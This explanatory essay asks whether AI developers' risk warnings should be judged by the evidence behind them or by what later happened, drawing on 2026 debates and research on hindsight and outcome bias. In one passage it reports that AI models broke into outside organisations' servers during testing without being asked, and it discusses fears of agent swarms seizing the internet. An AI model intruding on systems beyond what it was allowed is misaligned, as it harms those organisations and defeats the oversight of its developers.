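# Judging AI developers' risk warnings by what was reasonable at the time, not by what happened

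## What are the two ways of judging a warning?

Companies that build artificial intelligence often warn that their own systems may do serious harm. People can later judge such a warning in two ways. They can judge it *ex post* (Latin for "from after"), taking into account whether the harm occurred. Or they can judge it by its *ex ante* ("from before") reasonableness, which depends on whether the evidence the company had at the time, the damage it feared and the choices open to it justified speaking out.

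The two standards usually give the same verdict on a warning that something is nearly certain. They give different verdicts on warnings that a harm is possible but unlikely, and many warnings about AI are of that kind. If someone gives a catastrophe a one in ten chance and it does not happen, events have gone the way that person thought most likely, so the warning has not necessarily failed.

### The dispute of 2026

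Much of a public quarrel in September 2026 was about how to judge a warning. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), agreed in public. In a post reproduced in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade".

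Within days, the heads of two leading AI companies had joined in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to seize the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not put more time into safeguards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that development should go more slowly than it otherwise could.

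Both men had warned before, in milder terms. In 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no date and did not call for a slowdown. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was asking the industry to hold back the growth of its models' abilities so that work on the risks could keep up. In early November, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI #193* that Anthropic had added a line to its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The line told investors that the company might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

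One critic, Ball, replied in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that people have voiced such fears for years. Ball objected less to the numbers than to an industry setting the terms on which everyone else discusses its products. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" and that his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

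In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Jones (2026) made the plainest case for judging warnings by their outcomes. Jones listed the industry's alarms about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and concluded: "None of that has come to pass." Jones set these alongside failed promises, such as Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would be gone in two years. But Gates's prediction had a deadline, so anyone could see in 2006 that it had failed, whereas a warning that something might happen is much harder to prove wrong. Jones also complained that Coxon and Hubinger offered no evidence, an objection a reader could have made on the day they posted, without waiting for any outcome. Jones still described the threat from rogue AI as "very real", and worried that constant exaggeration stops the public from taking it seriously.

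### Belief, act and outcome

The disputants often talked past one another because a warning bundles together a belief, an act and, in time, an outcome.

The belief is a probability, even if the warner doesn't put a figure on it. Hubinger gave a figure, while Amodei said "might" in the remark about agent swarms. Whether a person really holds a belief is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that the warners are sincere, noting for instance that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before working in the technology industry. Marcus largely accepts that they are sincere but disputes the grounds for their beliefs. In Marcus's view, people who build AI models have no special knowledge of how the wider world works, which they would need to say how a machine might wipe out a species. Alexander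 and Marcus could both be right, because people often sincerely hold beliefs that the evidence doesn't support.

The act is what the warner does about the belief. Coxon resigned and spoke out. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on biological research into its latest models. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. A developer can also withhold a model, as OpenAI did for some months in 2019 with the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Some of these acts are far more drastic than others, so a belief that justifies one may not justify another. For example, a small chance that a model would help someone make a pathogen could be reason enough to add a filter but a poor reason to close the company.

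Several of the sharpest objections in 2026 were to the act of warning, not to the probabilities. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction pushes aside dangers already present, such as AI in weapons that kill people now. Others the agency interviewed thought that the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own regulation, shortly before offering shares to investors. Marcus holds that a decade of talk about doom has mainly made the AI companies richer. Even if all of that is correct, it doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe, because a self-serving motive is a reason to check a claim more closely but not evidence about how an AI system will behave. Likewise, Alexander's defence of the warners' honesty would not answer Shoker's objection, even if it succeeded completely.

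The outcome is what then happens, and it depends partly on the acts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster by how they train, test and restrain their models, so AI development is not a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. This is plausible, and it makes outcomes harder to interpret. If no swarm of agents has taken over the internet by September 2027, Amodei may have overrated the danger, or companies may have spent time on safeguards, as Amodei asked. The argument is also convenient for anyone who issues a warning, because it explains in advance why the harm might not appear.

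### Good decisions with bad results

People who study decisions for a living grade a choice by its quality at the moment of choosing, and they keep that grade apart from the result. The distinction gives a grid of four cells. Picture a guest who leaves a party after several drinks:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | The guest takes a taxi and gets home safely. | The guest takes a taxi, and a lorry runs a red light and hits it. |
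| **Bad decision** | The guest drives home drunk and arrives without a scratch. | The guest drives home drunk and hits a wall. |

Hardly anyone would call the drunken drive sensible because the driver arrived safely, or tell the injured passenger to drive next time. But in less obvious cases, people do judge decisions by their outcomes. Poker players call this "resulting". Psychologists call it outcome bias and distinguish it from hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one could have predicted it.

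Two companies each announce a 10% chance that somebody will use their new model to black out a city within the year. The first has spent a month on tests, in which the model got through most steps of such an attack on a replica of a power grid's control software, and has had outside engineers review the estimate. The second has tested nothing and picked a round number the week before a share sale. The year ends without a blackout. In the grid of judgments, the first warning belongs in the top row and the second in the bottom row, but the outcome barely helps an observer tell them apart, because a year without a blackout was likely even if 10% was exactly right. If a blackout had happened, the second company would have seemed farsighted despite having tested nothing.

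Warnings also don't fit neatly into the columns. A year without a blackout is a good outcome for the city, so both companies go in the left-hand column. But the same year tends to count as a failed prediction and hurt the reputation of whoever gave the warning. People excuse a drunk driver who gets home safely, yet they accuse a company of raising a false alarm even when it did its tests and gave an honest figure.

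### What a 10% chance of rain means

A warning, like a weather forecast, can be judged in two ways. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday evening that there is a 10% chance of rain on Tuesday. Judging the forecast *ex ante* means considering only what the forecaster had on Monday evening, such as pressure readings, satellite pictures and the output of weather models. Judging it *ex post* means considering Tuesday's weather as well. The forecast has resolved by midnight on Tuesday, because rain has either fallen or not. Similarly, a *resolved warning* is one whose stated event has either happened or failed to happen in its stated period. If the period ends without the harm occurring, the outcome is a *non-event*.

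Whether Tuesday is wet or dry, one day's weather cannot prove a 10% forecast of rain wrong, but a long run of such forecasts can be visibly wrong. If the forecaster says 10% on 200 different days and it rains on about 20 of them, the stated probabilities match the frequencies, and the forecasts as a group are well *calibrated*. If it rained on 60 of the 200 days, the forecasts were much too low, and if it rained on only two, they were too high.

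AI developers have no record comparable to the 200 days of forecasts. Most of the warnings at the centre of the 2026 dispute have not yet resolved. The period Amodei gave for the agent swarm ends between March and September 2027, and Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. The 2023 statement on extinction gives no period, so there is no date by which it can be said not to have come true. In the autumn of 2026 it is accurate to say that these harms have not happened, but for now that is about as weak as evidence against the warnings as a dry Monday night is against a forecast of rain on Tuesday.

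The difference between capability claims and harm claims also affects what critics and developers can fairly say to each other. A *capability claim* is a statement about what an AI system can do, and somebody can test it. The line in Anthropic's share filing is close to a pure capability claim, since the company can compare its pace of research with its own definition without waiting for a disaster. A *harm claim*, such as Hubinger's figure, is a statement that damage will or may occur in the world, and people can check it only against events.

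Events in the summer of 2026 affected the two kinds of claim differently. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. ABC7 San Francisco adds that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about products with every guardrail in place, but they still show that the models could break into real computer systems and did so without anyone asking them to. So Jones's verdict that none of it has come to pass holds for extinction but not, at least not without qualification, for loss of control, which was on the same list. Even so, a handful of intrusions during tests is far less than a seizure of the internet.

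### What there is to be said for each

One argument for judging a warning by its outcome is that the company that issued it does not decide the outcome. A company can always produce reasons for a past warning, and it chooses which of its test results to publish. If only reasons counted, a developer could warn of a catastrophe every year, enjoy the attention and never be held accountable. Jones is right that this harms the public, who find it harder to take a real emergency seriously when they remember inflated ones. Outcomes are an especially strong test of forecasts that name a date. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, discusses one such forecast from outside the companies, a scenario called "AI 2027", and observes that the year its authors had named as the most likely was by then six weeks away. But an uneventful 2027 would count against the forecast without refuting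 it, because the authors' medians were later, as Pinker acknowledges, and the machines in the scenario do not kill off humanity until 2030.

The argument for judging a warning by its reasons is that developers have to decide whether to speak using the test results they have, without knowing what will happen later. If the public treats each warning that isn't followed by harm as a false alarm, developers will learn to keep quiet until harm is almost certain, and by then a warning may be of little use. Judging by reasons is also less lenient than it sounds, because people can find fault with a warning as soon as it is made. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) says that some of the louder voices of 2023 and 2024 called for extreme measures "without having the evidence that would justify them". Amodei did not wait to see whether those people would turn out to be right, and anyone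 may ask now whether the evidence justifies Amodei's own warnings.

It is hard to agree on what was reasonable. According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC7 San Francisco, "No one knows" how reasonable the fears of 2026 are. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Hubinger's figure was therefore not unusual in the field. That is some evidence that the figure was reasonable, but the survey measures opinion, and Ball and Marcus both doubt that knowing how to build these systems qualifies anyone to predict their effects on the world. Better evidence would be the test results and internal records that a developer had when it decided to warn, but outsiders seldom see more of those than the developer chooses to release.

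## How does knowing the outcome change people's judgment?

Someone judging a developer's warning afterwards would know how things turned out, even if they also had every test result and internal record the developer had at the time. Half a century of experiments suggests that people find it very hard to set that knowledge aside.

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, brought the poker term "resulting" to a wider public. Her book *Thinking in Bets* (2018) opens with an American football game, the 2015 Super Bowl. In the last half-minute, the Seattle Seahawks were four points behind and one yard short of the line they had to cross to win. Their coach, Pete Carroll, called for a pass when almost everyone expected a run. An opponent caught the ball, Seattle lost, and commentators called Carroll's decision the worst in Super Bowl history. Duke points out that opponents had intercepted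 only about 2% of passes from that position in the previous fifteen seasons, and that a dropped pass would have stopped the clock and left time for another try. On those figures the call was defensible, and Duke thinks the same commentators would have called it brilliant if it had worked.

A fan who condemns Carroll may have come to believe, after the interception, that an interception had been likely all along, which is hindsight bias. Or the fan may accept the 2% and still think worse of the call than if a Seahawk had caught the ball, which is outcome bias. Showing the fan the original odds might correct hindsight bias but would not correct outcome bias, because a fan can accept those odds and still have it.

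### Hindsight bias: the odds look different afterwards

The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a short passage about an obscure event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four endings had been. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the "true" ending, which was different for each group and so false for three of them. Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who read only the passage and 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 such comparisons across the passages and groups, students who were told an ending rated it more likely than those who read only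 the passage, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The students also judged the evidence differently. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this sentence as far more important than other students did, presumably because it helped explain the victory.

A higher estimate is not necessarily a mistake, because a Gurkha victory is evidence of how strong the Gurkhas were, and nobody can look up the true odds of a war that happened once. Fischhoff therefore ran two further experiments in which the correct answers were those given by students who had not been told the ending. In one, students who knew the ending had to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the other, they had to guess the answers of fellow students who did not know it. Students able to ignore the ending would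 have matched those who had never heard it. Instead, they rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely in one experiment and 8.7 in the other, almost as large an increase as when nobody had asked students to ignore it.

Hindsight bias is less dependable than its fame suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce Fischhoff's findings, of which one, with 890 participants, succeeded and two failed. Some of the inconsistency may arise because the term "hindsight bias" covers several effects that can occur separately. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants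 remembered their own forecasts as closer to the outcome than they had been, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable after learning of it than before.

### Outcome bias: the verdict changes although the odds do not

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. Otherwise, people might reasonably have treated the outcome as evidence of facts that only the decision-maker knew. In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The decision's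 average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

Each student saw both endings of each case, placed far apart in the questionnaire. Many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated decisions lower when they turned out badly. Four of the eight wrongly thought they had ignored the outcomes.

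The original finding came from only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, after publicly registering their hypotheses and analysis. Each person read only one ending, just as people usually see only one outcome in life, and had to answer a question about the death rate correctly before giving a rating. The gap in ratings between the good and the bad ending was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average, and psychologists by convention call a gap of 0.8 large.) Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64, although that estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.21 to 1.08. Outcome bias therefore held up well when tested again, and believing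 that outcomes should not count was not enough to protect people from it.

Outcomes also affect whom people trust next. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined someone choosing between two decks of cards for them. A red card won $20 and a black card won nothing. Half the cards in one deck were red, and the other deck held an unknown mixture. In some versions, the person drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching after a red card is slightly foolish, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has plenty of them, while switching after a black card is sensible. But when the person made the foolish switch and won both times, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the person made the sensible switch and lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

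Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people overuse the rule of judging decisions by their results, which generally serves them well because bad results often come from bad decisions. A patient's death also draws attention to the arguments against operating, though this accounted for only part of the effect. A few participants seemed to regard luck as a lasting trait, and one wrote that a good outcome showed that the doctor "has good luck with his decisions".

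### From a distorted probability to blame

Outside the laboratory people seldom know the original odds, so the two biases can work together. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) traces how this happens in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In the main story, a strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, houses workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She thinks a flood is unlikely this year and spends the money for flood barriers on the workers' kitchens instead. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

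People who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely, that Ms Russel had been more negligent and that she deserved more blame. They blamed her more almost entirely because they believed she should have seen the danger coming. They also punished her more, but only about a third of the extra punishment came from their beliefs about risk and negligence. The rest was a direct response to the deaths.

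When Kneer and Skoczeń put the two versions side by side, most people blamed the two farmers equally, and about four in five gave practically the same probabilities for both. Kneer and Machery (2019) had already found much the same in *No luck for moral luck*, using two mothers who each leave a two-year-old alone by a bath. One child drowns and the other is unharmed, but the great majority of people who read both stories blamed the mothers equally. So most people do not believe, when they think about it, that luck should decide blame, but they let it do so when they see only one ending, as the public does with any real decision.

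In negligence cases, courts must judge defendants by what they should have known before the accident, so courts are an obvious place to look for hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a drawbridge. The city of Duluth had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter in case ice and debris got stuck under the bridge and dammed the river. Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing before any flood, and others heard the same evidence as a trial after a flood had damaged a bakery. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of those at the hearing wanted the operator, whereas 56.9% of those at the trial said the city should have hired one.

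Knowing the outcome also affects professional judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016), who gave 84 German judges a criminal case with or without its outcome. Those who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable, and as a result they found negligence more often. The judges had only one to eight years of trial experience, so the study doesn't show whether a longer career would have reduced the bias. The bias also appeared only for the specific harm in the case. The two groups did not differ on whether some kind of harm had been foreseeable.

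### Which remedies work

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, and neither does urging them to try harder or rewarding them for unbiased answers. Kamin and Rachlinski's review of earlier work lists all three among the methods that failed. In their own experiment, the judge explained the effect of hindsight to one group of jurors and asked them to consider other ways that events might have gone, but this made no significant difference.

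Kneer and Skoczeń had more success. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much people's judgments differed between the dry and flooded versions of the farmer's story under each remedy. "None clear" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Remedy | Perceived chance of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Readers estimate the chance before they learn the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
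| Readers see both possible endings, then learn which one happened | None clear | None clear | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| An expert witness puts the chance at 5% | None clear | None clear | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Asking people for an estimate beforehand helped only a little, while spelling out the outcome that didn't happen helped much more. The Duluth jurors had to imagine the alternatives for themselves, which may explain why they did not improve. Giving readers the expert's figure of 5% removed the clear differences in probability and negligence, although more than half still rated a flood as more likely than that. Some extra blame remained, as one would expect if outcome bias persists when the odds are fixed. A second story, about a driver speeding through a crossing, gave broadly similar results.

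Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest a stricter remedy, which is to give expert witnesses only the information the defendant had, without the outcome. They concede that this cannot work for a famous case, because the expert will already know how it ended. Anyone reviewing a well-known warning about AI would have the same problem.

### Do the findings apply to warnings?

In most of these experiments, people judge someone who took a risk more harshly if harm followed. Jones, by contrast, faulted people for warning of harms that had not happened. So the best-documented bias works mainly against those who fail to warn. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) gives the example of an Italian court that in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for not warning the public before an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. An appeal court cleared the scientists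 two years later.

Hindsight bias should make people judge a warning somewhat more harshly when the harm never comes, because once one outcome seems more likely, the others seem less likely. Fischhoff's students who believed that the British had won gave the Gurkhas a 14% chance of winning, against 21% among students who didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff also describes a study he did with Ruth Beyth, in which people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked up to six months later what they had predicted, they remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had to events they believed hadn't happened. If people who hear a warning do the same, then after a year without the harm they will remember being less worried than they were, and the warning will seem more alarmist.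 They may also be less prepared for the next danger, since *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) points out that people who underestimate how surprising the past was can expect many surprises in future.

Knowing the outcome probably changes people's judgment only modestly when a warning was about something unlikely. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. The smallest increase was about a fifth, and outcomes that had seemed likelier tended to gain less. If people give a disaster a 10% chance of happening in a given year, the odds of a year without one are nine to one. If no disaster happens and those odds go up by a fifth, people will remember the chance of disaster as about 8.5%. If the odds double, they will remember it as about 5%. This is only a rough guide, because no outcome in the experiment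 started with a chance above 44%, and the year without a disaster starts at 90%.

The closest evidence on outcome bias comes from Baron and Hershey's work on gambles, in which people judged a choice after learning what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. In one case, a man takes a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if he would have won nothing by gambling and 9.3 if he would have won the $300. Across four pairs of this kind, ratings were on average 5.03 points lower when the person had missed a better result. That is about half the 9.91-point gap between winners and losers among those who took the riskier option.

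A developer that holds back a model because of its own warning is in a similar position to the man with the $200. It has accepted a sure loss to avoid a possible one, and a year without incident makes that loss look unnecessary. However, people in the experiment knew exactly what the man had missed, whereas nobody finds out what would have happened if the developer had released the model. People also admired the man's caution less but did not condemn it, and their rating of 9.3 was still far above the −6.5 they gave to the man who gambled on the $300 and lost.

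Other results suggest that people do not always resent a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. In one of Baron and Hershey's medical cases, a doctor orders a test for a woman who has a 5% chance of cancer, and the test is negative. People rated the decision higher on the same scale when she turned out to be healthy (16.8) than when she had a cancer that the test had missed (11.2), although the test was even less useful to the healthy woman.

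Kamin and Rachlinski describe an experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry (1989), who asked students and people called for jury service to consider a lawsuit over an allegedly illegal search. Participants had more sympathy for the person suing if the police had found nothing than if they had found damning evidence, even though the legality of a search does not depend on what the police find. This is perhaps the closest that any of these experiments comes to a false alarm judged in hindsight. Its obvious weakness is that damning evidence also makes the person suing look like a criminal, and people may simply have less sympathy for criminals.

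One possible reason for the difference is that the test did the healthy woman little harm, while the search intruded on someone who seemed innocent. If so, people would readily forgive a warning that led only to more testing, and be harder on one that delayed a useful product or frightened the public. None of these studies tested that idea.

Research on weather warnings examines how false alarms affect people's response to the next warning, not whether people think the last one was unreasonable. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) defines a false alarm as a warning that no event follows. By that definition, about three in four American tornado warnings in 2003 were false, according to *False alarms and close calls*, which casts doubt on the common belief that false alarms make people less willing to respond. The data in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*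 support that belief. When the share of false alarms in an area was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher. This supports Jones's worry about crying wolf, but somebody who has sat through many false alarms may sensibly take less notice of warnings without thinking that the forecasters did anything wrong.

Unlike most participants in experiments, the people who judge AI developers often have something at stake. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* (2025) cites a study in which business students showed hindsight bias about their own team's good results and a competing team's failures, but not about their own failures or the competitor's good results. By analogy, if a company warned of a harm and a year passed without it, the company's rivals might feel they had always known the harm wouldn't happen, while the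 company might feel that this was hard to foresee.

None of these experiments asked people to rate a warning after the period it covered had ended. A direct test would give everyone the same warning, with the same evidence and the same stated chance of harm, say 10%. It would then tell some people that the harm had occurred, tell others that it had not, and tell the rest nothing about the outcome. Ratings from the last group would be the most useful, because they would help show whether a gap between the other two groups came from giving too much credit to a warning that came true or too little to one that did not.

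## When is the outcome fair evidence about a warning?

Baron and Hershey could call the effect of outcomes on their participants' judgments a bias because they had told the participants everything the decision-maker knew. Nobody outside an AI company knows everything the company knew when it issued a warning. An outsider who treats the outcome as evidence about the warning may therefore be reasoning well, depending on how much the company knew but didn't disclose.

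### Three classes of information

Baron and Hershey sort the information about a decision by who has it. Actor Information is what only the decision-maker knows, Judge Information is what only the person who later evaluates the decision knows, and Joint Information is what both know. The outcome is normally Judge Information.

| | The bypass operation in the experiment | A developer's warning |
|---|---|---|
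| **Actor Information** | None, by design | Unpublished test results, incident logs, internal forecasts |
| **Joint Information** | The 8% death rate and the expected gain in years of life | Published test results and the text of the warning |
| **Judge Information** | Whether the patient lived | Whether the harm came |

If there is no Actor Information, meaning relevant facts that the decision maker knew and the judge does not, the outcome is not evidence about the quality of the decision. A student who reads that the patient died already knows that the operation kills 8% of patients and that the doctor knew no more than that. The death shows only that this patient was among the 8%, which the doctor could not have known in advance.

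If there is Actor Information, the outcome is evidence about it. For example, if a hospital never reveals what risk its surgeon expected, a patient's death makes it somewhat more likely that the surgeon knew the risk was high. Baron and Hershey go further, accepting that someone who knows only the outcome may reasonably start by assuming that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident resulted from a bad decision.

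Outcomes can also help people estimate the odds for the next decision of the same kind, as a red card from the unknown deck did in the card experiment. A developer that warned of cyberattacks and saw none for a year might lower its estimate for its next model. Lowering it would not show that the first estimate was careless.

An outcome doesn't show how much the decision-maker cared about each possible result. One company may warn of a 2% chance because it thinks the harm would be enormous, while another may wait until the chance reaches 40% because it thinks the harm would be modest. If a year passes without the harm, outsiders may learn something about the probabilities the two companies had in mind, but not whether either was right about how bad the harm would be.

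### Private evidence and the motive to misstate it

Baron and Hershey think judging by outcomes is most useful when decision-makers know much more than the judge, and especially when they are "motivated to deceive their evaluators" about what they know. AI developers know a great deal that outsiders don't, particularly about models they have not released.

Developers have motives both to exaggerate and to play down the risks they know about. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two companies, before their planned share sales, trying to persuade investors that their businesses are sound and governments that their models are not unacceptably dangerous. An alarming statement about a model's hacking skills advertises how capable the model is, but it may also frighten investors or bring on regulation. In September OpenAI announced that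 its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. It planned to release the model widely but to limit the most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. The announcement is consistent with both boasting and restraint.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies, including Microsoft, wrote that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Having so many signatories makes it less likely that one company's share sale explains the letter. But their number adds little evidence about the attacks themselves if most of them relied on what a few developers had told them.

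A suspected motive is a good reason to give less weight to a company's account of its own evidence, but it does not make the outcome more informative. An observer who distrusts both companies that warned of a blackout still learns little by waiting until the end of the year to see whether one happens. It would be more useful for somebody without the same interests to examine the evidence, which would turn some of the Actor Information into Joint Information.

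### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Something close to this happened in the first week of December 2026. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on the Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA) pressed for faster encryption upgrades because of what AI companies had privately told it. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared.

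On the Saturday, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government, its Wednesday announcement had referred to these findings, and the public faced no immediate threat. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

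Anyone who had only that statement would have had to trust two companies with a stake in the matter, or wait to see whether somebody broke the codes. But better evidence was already available. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists on the Thursday that the discovery was new and "valid". His agency does not sell AI models, so its confirmation is stronger evidence on this point than the developers' own word.

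The confirmation was not fully independent, because the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. If its staff relied on American analysis, the two governments' agreement is weaker evidence than two separate checks would be.

Whitehouse also confirmed only that a weakness exists, which is close to a capability claim that experts can check. How soon anyone will do damage with it is a harm claim, and the British agency was less alarmed about that than the companies were. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and the agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for moving the most important systems to newer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to newer encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Their haste is some evidence that they believe their own warning,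 since the switch takes money and engineers' time, but they were also following the NSA's advice. Because they withheld the dates of discovery, the public cannot check that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

Four months earlier, Anthropic had published its evidence in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up and was harder to check. Even when a computer has checked a proof of such a result, a human expert often needs to confirm that it proves the right statement.

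Outsiders could check the HAWK claim themselves in July, but in December they had to rely on government agencies. Nobody had to wait for a forged signature or a stolen password in either case to find out whether the weakness was real. The same approach works less well for a warning like Hubinger's, because a reviewer could examine the evidence behind a 10% chance of extinction but could not confirm the figure by running code.

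### Bias or sensible inference?

Four years after their experiments, Hershey and Baron took up the question of when outcomes are fair evidence. In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), they criticised research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply with the same main title, objected that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". Lipshitz added that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether it is a bias.

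A bad result is evidence of a bad decision if bad results are more common after bad decisions than after good ones. But in strict logic, we can't conclude that a decision was probably bad just because bad decisions tend to have bad results and this result was bad. That is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, as when someone concludes that it has rained because the street is wet, though someone may have washed it. The decision may still have been good, particularly if bad decisions are rare or good ones often turn out badly. So Hershey and Baron's point is right, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to infer from a quiet year that a warning was careless, since a quiet year usually follows a careful warning of an unlikely harm too.

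Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) argue in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* that many supposed outcome effects are really inferences about how careful somebody was. In one study they discuss, participants read about Jenny, who accidentally burns her partner's hand while welding in a sculpture class. They blamed her more than if nobody had been hurt. But the story left out whether she had taken precautions, such as asking her partner to wear gloves, so they could reasonably suppose that she had not.

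Nobes and colleagues based their own experiments on the story of Peter Garmess, who hears noises in his house, takes a gun and shoots at a moving shadow. In the original 1989 study, people rated his blame at 3.61 out of 10 if the dead man was a burglar and 5.78 if he was an innocent family friend. Nobes and colleagues repeated the story with 300 people, giving Garmess either a gun or a baseball bat. The victim's identity now made only a slight difference, whereas people who thought Garmess more negligent judged him much more harshly. A second experiment, with 241 people, used starker contrasts by varying whether Garmess was armed at all and whether the supposed intruder was harmed at all. Blame again depended mainly on perceived negligence, but the outcome also had a strong direct effect on punishment.

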